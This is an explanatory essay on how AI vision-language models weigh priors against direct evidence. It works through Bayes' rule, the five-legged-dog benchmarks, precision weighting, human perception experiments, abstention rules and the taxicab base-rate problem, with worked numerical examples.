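# When an AI should rely on its priors over direct evidence, and how to test for it

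## Priors, evidence and tests that set them against each other

An AI system often can base an answer on both its prior, which is the probability it gives an answer before considering the evidence at hand, and the evidence itself, such as an image, document, sensor reading or report. The two usually agree. When they conflict, the system has to weigh one against the other. Researchers have built tests around such conflicts, mostly with images, and these tests generally count an answer that follows the prior as an error. But under probability theory, the prior should sometimes outweigh a direct observation, so a low score can have more than one explanation.

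The standard example is a picture of a five-legged dog. For *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) had an image generator draw well-known animals from the side and then add one leg to each. They discarded the poor images by hand, kept 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds, and asked several leading models, "How many legs does this animal have?" For the dog, a model typically answers "four". *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found much the same with altered counting images. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the right number 15.1% of the time and the expected but wrong number 84.5% of the time.

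Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, use the term prior override for cases where a model gives the answer its prior supports although the input shows another. This failure can look like blindness, as when a model miscounts the legs in a picture that plainly shows an extra one. They point out that the answer is equally fluent whether it follows the prior or the image, so a user cannot tell that the model has disregarded the image. In *CounterCount* (2026), the accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on ordinary images to 49.5% on altered ones, while human accuracy stayed near the ceiling.

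The same answer might also be sound inference. Five-legged dogs are extremely rare, rarer than photographs in which a dog seems to have five legs because another dog is standing behind it. In a 2025 Hacker News discussion of the benchmark, reproduced on the site frontpage, one commenter made this argument and added that real use contains no five-legged dogs, so the test itself creates a gap between training and use. Others replied that the model has a direct, unobstructed view of the animal and that a person would have no trouble with the same photograph. The disagreement is partly factual, about how often such pictures mislead and how well the model sees.

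### Where a model's priors come from

The models in these tests are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. In a common design, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model processes them with the question. Training links the two components. Trott explains in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)* that a model trained on text alone learns that "apple" occurs near "red" and "delicious", while a VLM also learns which images someone might describe as containing an apple.

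Much of what a VLM has learned about apples or dogs comes from text. Developers often train the language model on text first and attach the vision encoder afterwards, and there is far less paired image and caption data than text. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, put the difference at several orders of magnitude. A model can therefore have a strong prior about the stripes on the American flag or the legs of a chicken before it processes any picture. Asking the model the question without the image gives a rough measure of that prior.

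### Bayes' rule

People combine priors and evidence all the time. Kucharski's *Introducing RoséBench* gives the example of a friend who writes, "someone gave me an amazing rose recently". The reader has a prior about whether this friend is more likely to write about flowers or wine, and the wording is the evidence. If the friend talks about wine constantly and rarely types accents, "rosé" may be the better reading even though the friend typed "rose".

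The usual source of a prior is a base rate: how often something is true in a stated population. For a diagnosis, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of how commonly a disorder occurs in the most relevant sub-population to which the patient belongs. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if its rival is. The posterior is the probability of an answer after Bayes' rule has combined prior and evidence. The rule is simplest in odds, where the odds of an answer are its probability divided by that of its rival:

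posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For two rival answers A and B and evidence E, this is

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

Arbital's *Bayes' rule* uses an HIV screening test as an example. In the example, about 1 blood donor in 100,000 has the virus, so the prior odds of infection are 1 to 100,000. The test is positive for 99.7% of infected donors and 0.2% of uninfected ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 500. After a positive result, the odds of infection are 500 to 100,000, or 1 to 200. The donor has only about a 0.5% chance of being infected, even though the test is a good one.

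Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

In base-10 logarithms, the donor's prior odds are −5 and the test result adds 2.7, giving −2.3. Infection is the more probable answer only when the sum is above zero. If the person had instead come for a test after a known exposure, with prior odds of 1 to 100, the sum would be −2 + 2.7 = +0.7, or odds of about five to one in favour of infection. The same test result can therefore lead to opposite conclusions depending on the choice of base rate.

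The additive form also describes what models do. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave VLMs a passage and an image that supported different answers. They modelled the log-odds of the model's choice as its prior plus the evidence from each source, with one weight for text and another for images. The approach comes from research on human perception, where it explains why people rely less on sight when the view is poor. Vankadaru and DuTell likewise found that the clarity of the image and the strength of the prior add in log-odds. They did not test whether the models weight the two optimally, and a model can add both terms correctly while giving one far too little weight.

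### How the tests create a conflict

Researchers test what a model does when its prior and the evidence disagree by using counter-stereotypical inputs, which are chosen or made to contradict what is usually true. One kind is a counterfactual image, which is edited or generated to contradict a well-known fact, such as a three-stripe logo with a fourth stripe added.

Luo and colleagues wrote explicit rules for such a test. The question alone must make the usual answer very probable and the test answer very improbable. Adding the image must reverse this. One of their questions is about the tall animal with the longest neck, which suggests a giraffe, but the picture may show an elephant or a camel.

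Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence that the image must provide to satisfy these rules. Suppose the test answer has a probability of at most 1% before the image and at least 95% after it. The odds must then move from 1 to 99 against to 19 to 1 in favour, which requires a likelihood ratio of at least about 1,900. Luo and colleagues relied on human expectations, and their human participants answered about 98% of the questions correctly, so the pictures evidently are that informative for people. The rules do not guarantee that the same picture is as informative for a model, whose vision may be worse. A benchmark of this kind establishes that the evidence should persuade a human viewer, but a model's score depends on both how well it sees and how it weighs what it sees.

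The pictures are hard to produce because image generators have priors too. For *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images* (2026), a language model wrote captions of improbable scenes, such as a small wooden boat in a modern bathroom, for an image generator to draw. When Vo and colleagues asked an image generator for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports similar difficulty, although its count of rejected images also includes ambiguous and badly drawn ones. A sound test therefore needs human review, because an ambiguous picture is weak evidence that may be reasonable to discount.

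### Three senses of a right answer

The argument over the five-legged dog runs together three separate questions.

The simplest criterion is whether the answer is true, which depends on what the question asks. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) pairs a picture of a blue strawberry with two questions, one about the colour in the image and one about the colour strawberries usually are. "Red" is a true answer only to the second. "How many legs does this animal have?", asked about a picture of a dog edited to have five legs, is a little less clear. The answer is five if the question is about the picture, but may well be four if it is about the living dog in the picture. The benchmark's question is meant to be about the picture, and most readers would take it that way. But people often use an image to find out about the thing it shows, such as a patient or a road.

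An answer can be wrong and still be the best one given what the system could perceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes the ideal that a rational believer proportions confidence to the total evidence. A doctor who tells a donor with a positive screening result that infection is unlikely has reasoned correctly, even though roughly one such donor in 200 is infected. By the same standard, "four" was a good answer from a model that could barely make out the legs, but a bad one from a model that registered five legs with near certainty.

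Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders and recovered the leg count with 95.26% accuracy. In *CounterCount*, directing a model's attention to the relevant region moved its answers towards what the image showed. Both findings are evidence against poor vision as the explanation for the wrong answers, at least in the models tested. They don't settle whether the models should have trusted the image over their priors, because a reading that is right 95% of the time is weaker evidence than the HIV test, which could not overcome a prior of 1 in 100,000.

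We can also judge the policy behind an answer by how well it does over the deployment distribution, the mix of cases a system meets in actual use. Among 100,000 blood donors, the screening test would flag about 200 healthy people and the one who is infected. Believing every positive result would produce about 200 errors, while dismissing them all would produce only one but miss the infected donor. Counting errors would favour dismissal, yet a sensible blood service retests everyone the test has flagged. Vankadaru and DuTell raise the same concern about VLMs in medicine and driving, where a rare case, such as a tumour on a scan or debris in a traffic lane, can matter far more than the many routine ones.

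The mix of cases also depends on who asks and why. People seldom need a machine to count the legs of an ordinary dog. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion said that a request to count a lion's legs would itself suggest a psychology experiment, which is a reason to doubt the usual number. Models also respond to such signs. In *CounterCount*, telling them that counts might be unusual made them rely more on the image.

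These judgements can differ. Someone may accept that "four" is an incorrect answer for the picture, think that a model with weak vision was right to give it, and still refuse to use that model in a veterinary clinic.

### Inputs about objects and inputs about people

Counter-stereotypical inputs concern either objects (here including animals, logos and colours) or people, such as a male nurse or a female surgeon. *VisoGender* (2023), an early image test involving people, contains 690 images covering 23 occupations and checks whether a model chooses the right pronoun in phrases such as "the doctor and his/her stethoscope". Researchers use the word "bias" for both kinds, although Vo and colleagues distinguish their work from studies of social bias.

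The prior that a nurse is a woman is much weaker than the prior that a dog has four legs. Almost no dog has five legs, but Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, cite official figures in which 87.3% of American nurses are women. The odds against a given nurse being a man are thus only about seven to one, and any evidence with a likelihood ratio above seven in favour of a man should reverse the guess. A clear photograph of a man has a far higher ratio, so answering "woman" when shown one is very hard to defend.

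Models mostly avoid this mistake. Marin-Llobet and colleagues report that VLMs describe gender accurately when it is plainly visible, and *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) found that language models overcame occupational stereotypes when a sentence contained explicit information against them. Models do worse without such evidence. When told to guess the gender of faceless figures, the four VLMs that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested called hairdressers male in 88 to 97% of images, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. That default followed neither the image nor the base rate. When asked only to describe what the person was doing, most of the models avoided mentioning gender, which is often the better response.

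A model's prior can also point in the right direction but be much too strong. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), six image generators drew every nurse as a woman, and five of the six drew 92 to 100% of surgeons as men, although 17% of surgeons in Britain are women. A case for relying on priors has to rest on how often a thing is true, which can differ from the strength of the model's prior.

Anyone deciding how a system should weigh its priors against direct evidence has to start by calculating the ideal answer for a stated prior and a stated quality of evidence. Without that answer, nobody can tell a good score from a bad one. The calculation needs a base rate, and which one to use is seldom obvious, especially for people. If the evidence is a document, someone also has to judge its source. After that, it makes sense to read the existing benchmark scores, measure how much weight a particular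 model gives to its priors and to the evidence, and only then design a test.

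## Calculating when the prior should outweigh a noisy observation

### The five-legged dog in figures

Bayes' rule reduces the dispute over the five-legged dog to a calculation with three inputs. The figures here are assumptions, chosen to be round.

Suppose a model receives one dog photograph showing five legs, whether real or edited, for every 100,000 showing four. Suppose also that its vision registers five legs in 95% of the photographs that show five and in 1 in 1,000 of those that show four, perhaps because a second dog is standing behind the first. A reading of "five" is then 0.95 / 0.001 = 950 times as probable if the photograph shows five legs as it is if the photograph shows four.

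posterior odds of five = 1/100,000 × 950 = 0.0095

That is a probability of about 0.9% for five legs and 99% for four. Counting cases gives the same result. Given 100 million four-legged pictures and 1,000 five-legged ones, the model would register five legs about 100,000 times by mistake and 950 times correctly.

Five legs becomes the better answer once the likelihood ratio passes 100,000. If the model detects 95% of five-legged dogs, the misreading rate has to fall below 0.95 / 100,000, or about 1 in 105,000. Better detection hardly helps, because even if the model registered every five-legged dog, the likelihood ratio would rise only from 950 to 1,000.

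| How often four legs read as five | Likelihood ratio | Probability of five, ordinary photographs | Probability of five, half the images altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 19 | 0.02% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,500 | 9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 105,000 | about 100,000 | 50% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 90% | over 99.99% |

The top row is close to the accuracy of the classifier that Vo and colleagues trained on the output of vision encoders. A test of ordinary size cannot show that a model has reached the break-even rate in the fourth row. If a model makes no mistakes on n four-legged pictures, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so a developer would need more than 300,000 pictures without an error to show this.

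The misreading rate should also match the kind of picture. An average of 1 in 1,000 may combine crowded scenes, where legs are easy to confuse, with clear side views, where mistakes almost never happen. People who object that the dog is in plain view are in effect claiming that the rate for such pictures is far below the average. If it is one in a million, they are right, and the probability that the dog has five legs is about 90%. Whether a model should be as confident depends on how accurately it reads clear views and whether it can tell them from confusing ones.

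The last column changes only the population. In a test where half the images show an altered dog, the prior odds are even, so a model should follow its readings if they are at all informative. The best policy therefore depends on the population the images come from, and choosing the right population is a separate problem. Over 100,000 ordinary photographs, following every reading would produce about 100 errors, while always answering "four" would produce about one. In the half-altered test, following the readings would score about 97%, compared with 50% for always answering "four".

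A user's question can also change the odds. Suppose a user asks, "Is something wrong with this dog's legs?", and people would ask this about half of all five-legged pictures but only 1 in 10,000 ordinary ones. The question then has a likelihood ratio of 5,000, which raises the odds of five legs from 1:100,000 to 1:20 before the model processes the picture. A reading of "five", with its likelihood ratio of 950, raises them to 47.5:1, or a probability of about 98%. With that reading, five is the better answer whenever the question is more than about 105 times as likely to accompany a five-legged picture as an ordinary one.

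Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the model's errors don't depend on what prompted the question. This may be false, because people might ask about a dog's legs when the picture is confusing, and models misread confusing pictures more often. If the model misreads 1 in 20 of the pictures that prompt the question, the reading's likelihood ratio is only 19, and the final odds are slightly below even.

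Models respond to such cues, though unevenly. When Vankadaru and DuTell asked three VLMs about pictures of odd scenes, the answers matched the image 73 to 74% of the time. Adding a sentence that called the image unusual raised this to 76–79%, while adding one that stated the normal answer cut it to 16–19%. The statistical model the researchers had fitted without the added sentences predicted a drop less than half as large. The actual drop is hard to justify unless the VLM treats the sentence as a hint about the right answer, because the normal answer is already part of its prior.

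### When to believe an improbable report

These figures might suggest that nobody should believe a report of something sufficiently improbable. David Hume came close to this view in "Of Miracles", a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). If a witness claims to have seen a dead man restored to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the witness is lying or mistaken, or that the event happened, and he rejects the less probable option as "the greater miracle". In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, Millican (2025) shows that this comparison works well for a yes/no test for a rare disease, and credits Hume with implicitly identifying the base rate fallacy, which here means ignoring how rare the disease is.

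Richard Price prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication. According to Stigler's *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (2018), Price wrote roughly half of the essay, including all the numerical examples, and wanted to refute Hume on miracles.

Price imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and reports nine uncommon facts, such as a death by lightning or the birth of triplets. Each fact is much less probable than an error by the newspaper, so a reader following Hume's rule would reject all nine, although six are true.

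The conclusion is correct, but Price has assumed most of it. If the newspaper is right about two in three of the uncommon facts it reports, that figure is already a posterior, and multiplying it by the rarity of triplets would count the prior twice. Millican notices that Price makes a related slip elsewhere, moving from the chance that a witness will report truly to the chance that a given report is true. A developer can also count the prior twice. If a model's "five" answers are correct two times in three in actual use, that figure already reflects the rarity of five-legged dogs.

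Price's lottery is a better guide. Any particular winning number is extremely improbable, yet people rightly believe an ordinary report of it. Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure*, works through the reason. A witness who is wrong one time in ten announces that ticket 79 has won. If there are 1,000 tickets, the prior odds are 1 to 999. But when the witness makes a mistake, there are 999 wrong numbers to choose from, so an error will produce "79" only rarely:

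P("79" | 79 won) = 0.9

P("79" | another ticket won) = 0.1 / 999

likelihood ratio = 0.9 × 999 / 0.1 = 8,991

posterior odds = 8,991 / 999 = 9

The report is 90% likely to be true, even in a lottery with a million tickets, because adding tickets makes the win and this particular false report less probable by the same factor.

Earman contrasts this with an urn that holds one white ball and 999 black ones. The witness again gets the colour wrong one time in ten and reports "white". Every mistake about a black ball now produces a report of "white", so the likelihood ratio is only 9, and the probability that the ball was white is 1/112, or less than 1%. Price overlooked this difference. He claimed that if a witness who is right nine times in ten reports a black ball from a heap of 99 white balls and one black, the odds are nine to one that the ball was black. With equal error rates for both colours,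 the odds are 1 to 11.

A low prior alone never discredits a report. It has to be compared with the chance that an error would produce exactly this report. Under Millican's revision of Hume's rule, a report can make an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report would be even less probable than the event itself, supposing the event did not happen. In the dog example, a false "five" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a five-legged picture 1 in 100,000. The false report is about 100 times as probable as the event, so the report can't make five legs more likely than not.

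Reading a serial number is like the lottery example. A particular six-digit number may have a prior of one in a million, but if misreadings are scattered across the other possibilities, a reading from a model that is right 90% of the time still warrants 90% confidence. Counting a dog's legs is more like the urn example, because nearly all dogs have four and miscounts fall on a few neighbouring numbers.

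Earman also covers a witness who has a bet on ticket 79 and is tempted to announce it falsely. If every false report were "79", the lottery would give the same result as the urn, 1/112. VLMs' errors also favour one answer, but it is usually the expected one, which makes their unexpected answers more credible. Suppose a model reports five legs in only 30% of five-legged pictures, but in one in a million four-legged ones. It would miss most of the altered dogs and do badly on a benchmark. Yet its likelihood ratio for "five" would be 300,000, and even among ordinary photographs, about three-quarters of its reports of five legs would be correct.

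### Weighting measurements by their precision

With leg counts, one whole number has to replace another. For a quantity such as a length or a speed, the best estimate can lie between the prior and the measurement. If uncertainty about both follows a normal distribution, it is an average in which each is weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

estimate = (prior precision × prior mean + measurement precision × measurement) / (prior precision + measurement precision)

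Another way to write this is to start at the prior mean and move part of the way towards the measurement:

estimate = prior mean + K × (measurement − prior mean)

K = prior variance / (prior variance + measurement variance)

K is the Kalman gain in its simplest form. The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects with noisy sensors, repeats this step, using each estimate as the prior for the next measurement.

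Suppose that interior doors have an average height of 200 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and that a system measures one at 220 cm. If it uses a laser with a standard error of 1 cm, the measurement's weight K is 25 / (25 + 1) = 0.96 and the estimate is 219.2 cm. If it guesses from a photograph with a standard error of 20 cm, K is 25 / (25 + 400) = 0.06 and the estimate is 201.2 cm. The prior and the measurement get equal weight when the standard error is 5 cm.

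The size of the disagreement is also informative. With the laser, a gap of 20 cm or more should occur for only about 1 door in 11,000, so it is a reason to check whether this is an interior door and whether the laser has failed. With the photograph, a gap that large is unremarkable. The formula doesn't account for a broken sensor or the wrong kind of door, so someone who suspects either has to compare those explanations separately, much as in the leg example.

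### Human perception with weak evidence

Human vision seems to make similar compromises. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson modelled how people judge the speed and direction of moving patterns in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (2002). They assumed that visual measurements contain normally distributed noise and that slow movement is more common than fast. The model's only adjustable number is the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior.

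For a pattern moving along a single line, their estimator reduces to

estimated speed = true speed × S / (S + r)

where S grows with the square of the pattern's contrast and r is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. If S is nine times r, the estimate is 90% of the true speed. Halving the contrast divides S by four, and the estimate falls to 69%. People do judge faint patterns to be slower than bold ones, and Weiss and colleagues suggest that this may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

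Their own experiment used a rhombus moving horizontally. A thin rhombus appears to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat one appears to move horizontally at both. The model predicts this, because the edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel and so give less information about its direction. Three people viewed low-contrast rhombuses ranging from thin to fat, with 100 presentations each, and indicated the direction with a mouse cursor. The model closely fitted the results of the one person whose data the paper plots, and the other two showed a similar effect. Making the adjustable number ten times larger or smaller did not change the general pattern.

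The model by Weiss and colleagues also matched the general pattern of results in several earlier experiments by other researchers. In a commentary on the paper, Geisler, a vision scientist, concluded that these illusions may be what a rational perceptual system would produce. But Weiss and colleagues had no direct evidence that slow movement is more common or that the noise takes the form they assumed, and they set the model's adjustable number by hand for each experiment. Their results show that a sensible prior could cause these errors, but not that people use the correct one.

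In an older experiment that is closer to the altered dog, Bruner and Postman (1949, *On the Perception of Incongruity*) showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe using a tachistoscope, a device that displays images for brief, precisely controlled times. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. The exposures began at 10 milliseconds and grew longer until the student named the card correctly twice in a row or the time reached one second.

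Students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise normal cards and 114 to recognise altered ones. They recognised every normal card within 350 milliseconds, but only 89.7% of the altered cards within a second. At some point, 27 of the 28 students reported an altered card as a normal one, for instance calling a red six of spades the six of hearts. Half of them also reported seeing a compromise colour, such as purple or brown, on the red spades and clubs.

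Students recognized altered cards faster once they had seen one. Those who saw an altered card first needed 360 milliseconds to recognize it, and those who had seen only normal cards needed 420, which was not a significant difference. After one altered card, students needed 230 milliseconds for the next, and after two or three they needed 84. Practice with the device cannot be the main explanation, since practice on normal cards did not help. The students seem to have learned that the pack contained odd cards, which is the same kind of change as moving from ordinary photographs to a test full of altered ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall average of 114 milliseconds, so their direction is more reliable than their exact values.

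Bruner and Postman thought that people ward off the unexpected for as long as they can. A Bayesian account can explain slow recognition without such resistance, because a brief glimpse is weak evidence and an improbable card requires more evidence. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only one replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011, which had a mixed outcome and did not support resistance to incongruity. But the Bayesian account doesn't justify every error. A full second is a long look at a playing card, and students who still could not name it were probably giving their expectations too much weight.

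### Estimating size from a single photograph

A photograph alone is weak evidence of an object's size, however well a model sees, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away. *Ill-Posed by Design* (Meivar, Perek and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this problem, Metric VQA, which asks for an object's height, width or depth in centimetres. Most of its 10,813 questions are about nine kinds of object in an existing dataset, Objectron. Another 331 are about objects that the researchers measured with a tape in 70 everyday scenes.

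An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true size. In the everyday scenes, ChatGPT 5.5 scored 36.9% from the question alone, while the best of 12 open-weight VLMs scored 30.8% with the image. One person who estimated all the sizes from the photographs scored 39.3%.

ChatGPT outscored the best VLMs without seeing the photographs because it had better knowledge of typical sizes, not because the photographs made the VLMs worse. Two VLMs tied for the best score, and the photographs helped both. Qwen3.5-397B scored 24.8% without images and six percentage points higher with them, while Qwen3-VL-235B improved by ten points. ChatGPT's 6.1-point lead over these models amounts to only about 20 questions.

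On Objectron, the two largest Qwen models scored 43.6% and 38.9%, beating the text-only score of 32.4%. The person's advantage in the everyday scenes was also larger when measured by average error, which was 6.5 cm for the person, 9.5 cm for ChatGPT without images and 10.3 cm for the best VLM. The photographs evidently contain useful information about size, which people extract better than these models do.

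Meivar and colleagues altered the pictures to find out how the VLMs estimated size. Showing a different object from the one in the question clearly reduced accuracy for 8 of the 12 models, by up to 20 points. When they isolated an object on a grey background and enlarged it, no model's median estimate changed. Bending the straight lines of a scene, which distorts its perspective, clearly reduced accuracy for only one model. The models seem to identify the object and then give a typical size for its kind.

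This is partly sensible, because identifying the object narrows the prior from things in general to, say, microwaves, and an object's size in the frame reveals little about its real size unless its distance is known. But a nearby door or coffee cup gives some idea of scale, and the models made little use of perspective. Meivar and colleagues fine-tuned three of the smaller models on the task, which raised their scores but didn't teach them to use perspective. They conclude that nobody should treat a VLM's estimate in centimetres as a measurement.

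### Answering, looking again or abstaining

The best action for a system depends on both its posterior and the consequences of each kind of error, of giving no answer and of gathering more evidence.

The standard rule for abstaining comes from Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it for the case where a correct answer costs nothing, any wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c, which is less than 0.5:

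answer if the most probable answer has a probability above 1 − c; otherwise abstain

Answering has an expected penalty equal to the chance of being wrong. If the penalty for abstaining, c, is 0.2, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. In the original dog example, it should answer "four", which is 99% probable. When a question's wording suggests something odd but the picture is confusing, the two answers are almost equally likely, so it should abstain.

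Errors often have unequal costs. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general form of Chow's rule, which is to abstain when the expected cost of answering is at least the cost of abstaining. Suppose a veterinary clinic uses the model to check photographs, and that missing a fifth leg costs 100 times as much as reporting one that isn't there. With the same 0.94% probability of five legs, the expected costs are

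answer "four": 0.0094 × 100 = 0.94

answer "five": 0.9906 × 1 = 0.99

abstain: 0.20

The clinic's system should abstain and pass the picture to a person, even though it assigns a 99% probability to the dog having four legs. With these figures, abstaining is better than answering "four" when a miss is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm.

Looking again can be better than abstaining. Suppose a second look has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. If it also gives "five", the likelihood ratios multiply to 902,500 and the probability of five legs rises to 90%. If it gives "four", that probability falls to about 0.05%. The system can then answer in either case, with an average loss of about 0.05 instead of the 0.20 for abstaining, so a second look is worthwhile if taking it adds a loss of less than 0.15. When both errors have a loss of 1, a second look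 reduces the average loss by only about 0.008, because "four" was already a fairly safe answer.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on whether the observations are independent. Earman describes Charles Babbage's 1838 argument that enough independent witnesses can establish any event that is not impossible. Earman shows that each witness need only be more likely to report the event when it happened than when it did not, by a margin that doesn't shrink toward zero as witnesses are added. But running the same model twice on the same photograph is more like asking one witness twice. If half of the misreadings recur on the second look, two readings of "five" have a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,800, and the probability of five legs is still below 2%. A second photograph, a different angle or a separate model is more likely to provide independent evidence.

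The system also has to combine its looks correctly. If it looks five times and accepts "five" whenever any look gives that answer, it will catch nearly every five-legged dog, but the false alarm rate rises to about 5 in 1,000. A "five" reached this way is weaker evidence than a "five" from a single look, because the likelihood ratio falls from 950 to about 200.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, found the same problem in practice. They had vision-language models check whether claimed objects were present in images. With one model, a system that could only answer or abstain had to abstain on 82% of claims to keep the share of false claims among those it asserted below 5%. They then let the system zoom in on parts of the image and use the highest score from any view. This can only raise a claim's score, whether or not the claim is true. When they kept the old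 threshold for asserting a claim, the share of false claims exceeded the target in all 300 random splits of the data.

They addressed this by setting the threshold from scores taken after the extra looks. With a guaranteed limit of 10% false claims, the system could then assert 32% of claims, compared with 23% without extra looks. With a limit of 5%, it could assert only 6%, compared with 14% without extra looks, because choosing among more settings required a stricter statistical correction.

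Developers can also train a model to make the choice itself. *ZoomLynx* (Wei, Shi et al., 2026) trained a small VLM to answer, stop or zoom in, with at most three zooms per question. The model zoomed in on 28% of questions it could answer from the full image, down from 75%, and on 87% of questions that required a closer look, up from 83%. It also abstained on 59 of 74 unanswerable questions, up from 52.

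Wei and colleagues then trained a variant with rewards for correct answers and a penalty for each zoom. Needless zooming fell further, to 20%, but the variant also zoomed less often when it needed to. It abstained on only 44 of the 74 unanswerable questions and made up answers to the other 30, twice as many as before. This second round of training included no unanswerable questions, so the zoom penalty may not be the main cause of the increase.

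## Choosing the right base rate, including base rates about people

The calculation for the five-legged dog assumed a base rate of 1 in 100,000. In practice, someone has to choose that number, and the choice can reverse the answer. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for half a century about how people make that choice, mostly focusing on a puzzle about a taxi.

### The taxicab problem

A cab hits someone at night and drives away. In that city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests the witness under the same conditions and finds that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Blue?

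Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, solve the problem with Bayes' rule:

posterior odds of Blue = 15/85 × 80/20 = 12/17

That is a probability of 41%, and counting cases gives the same result. In 1,000 such accidents, 150 would involve Blue cabs, and the witness would call 120 of them Blue. The other 850 would involve Green cabs, and the witness would call 170 of those Blue by mistake. So 120 of the 290 reports of "Blue", or 41%, would be correct. The testimony is still useful, since it raises the probability of Blue from 15% to 41%. If the witness had said "Green", the probability of Green would have been 96%.

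Tversky and Kahneman report that 80% was both the median and the most common answer across slightly different versions of the problem. When they left out the witness, almost everyone answered 15%, so people understood the base rate but ignored it once they had testimony. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, swapped the colours and gave the problem mainly to applicants to the Hebrew University. She found that 36% answered 80% and only about 10% answered close to 41%.

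Bar-Hillel argues that people rank information by how relevant it seems and base their judgment on the more relevant item. They combine two items only when both seem about equally relevant. In one of her variations, the injured pedestrian didn't see the cab but heard an intercom, which is installed in 80% of the smaller company's cabs and 20% of the larger company's. The arithmetic is the same, yet the median answer fell to 48%. The intercom percentages describe the fleets, much like the base rate, whereas a witness describes the particular cab.

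People also give a base rate more weight when it suggests a cause. Tversky and Kahneman told another group that the two companies were about the same size but that Green cabs had 85% of the accidents. That group's median answer was 60%. A high accident rate suggests reckless drivers, which gives people a reason to suspect any particular Green cab. Kahneman later called two such versions "mathematically indistinguishable" in a passage quoted in *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs*. They are equivalent only if Blue and Green cabs in the original problem are equally likely to have an accident, which isn't stated.

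### Objections that change the right answer

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen objects to the standard solution partly because the problem states the wrong base rate. The court needs to know what share of accidents like this one involve Blue cabs, and Blue's share of the city's cabs is only a rough guide to that. Blue might run most of the night shifts, or work mainly in the district where the accident happened. If Blue cabs had half of such accidents, the prior odds would be even and 80% would be the correct answer.

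The objection is sound, and it can change the answer. The witness's likelihood ratio is 4, so Blue becomes the more probable colour once Blue cabs have more than 20% of the relevant accidents. But for someone who knows only the fleet sizes, the fleet share is still a better starting point than even odds. Even odds would require each Blue cab to be nearly six times (85/15) as likely as each Green cab to be in such an accident.

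However, it may not justify a figure as exact as 41%. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), the philosopher Isaac Levi distinguishes between being required to match one's probability to a base rate and being permitted to, and allows for indeterminate probabilities. If a juror can say only that Blue cabs have between 10% and 40% of the relevant accidents, the posterior lies between 31% and 73%.

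In *Base Rates in Bayesian Inference* (1983), the psychologist Michael Birnbaum questioned the figure for the witness's accuracy. He pointed out that witnesses may also know which cabs are common and adjust their reports accordingly. He used signal detection theory, which separates a witness's sensitivity (how different the two colours look to the witness) from the criterion (how blue a cab has to look before the witness says "Blue"). The witness may have used a different criterion on the street than in the court's test, so the error rates the court measured may not apply there.

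Suppose that the impressions of each colour follow normal distributions with equal spread, and that a witness who knows the city's mix of cabs tries to make as few mistakes as possible. This witness would say "Blue" only when a cab looked very blue. With the same eyesight as before, the witness would call about 43% of Blue cabs and 3% of Green cabs "Blue". The likelihood ratio for a "Blue" report would rise from 4 to about 14, and the probability that the cab was Blue would be 71%.

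The same problem arises with a model. A developer might measure how often it wrongly answers "five" in a test full of altered dogs, then combine that error rate with how rare five-legged dogs are in actual use. This works only if the model needs as much evidence to answer "five" in use as it does in the test. If it needs more when the pictures look ordinary, its rare reports of five legs deserve more confidence than the test suggests.

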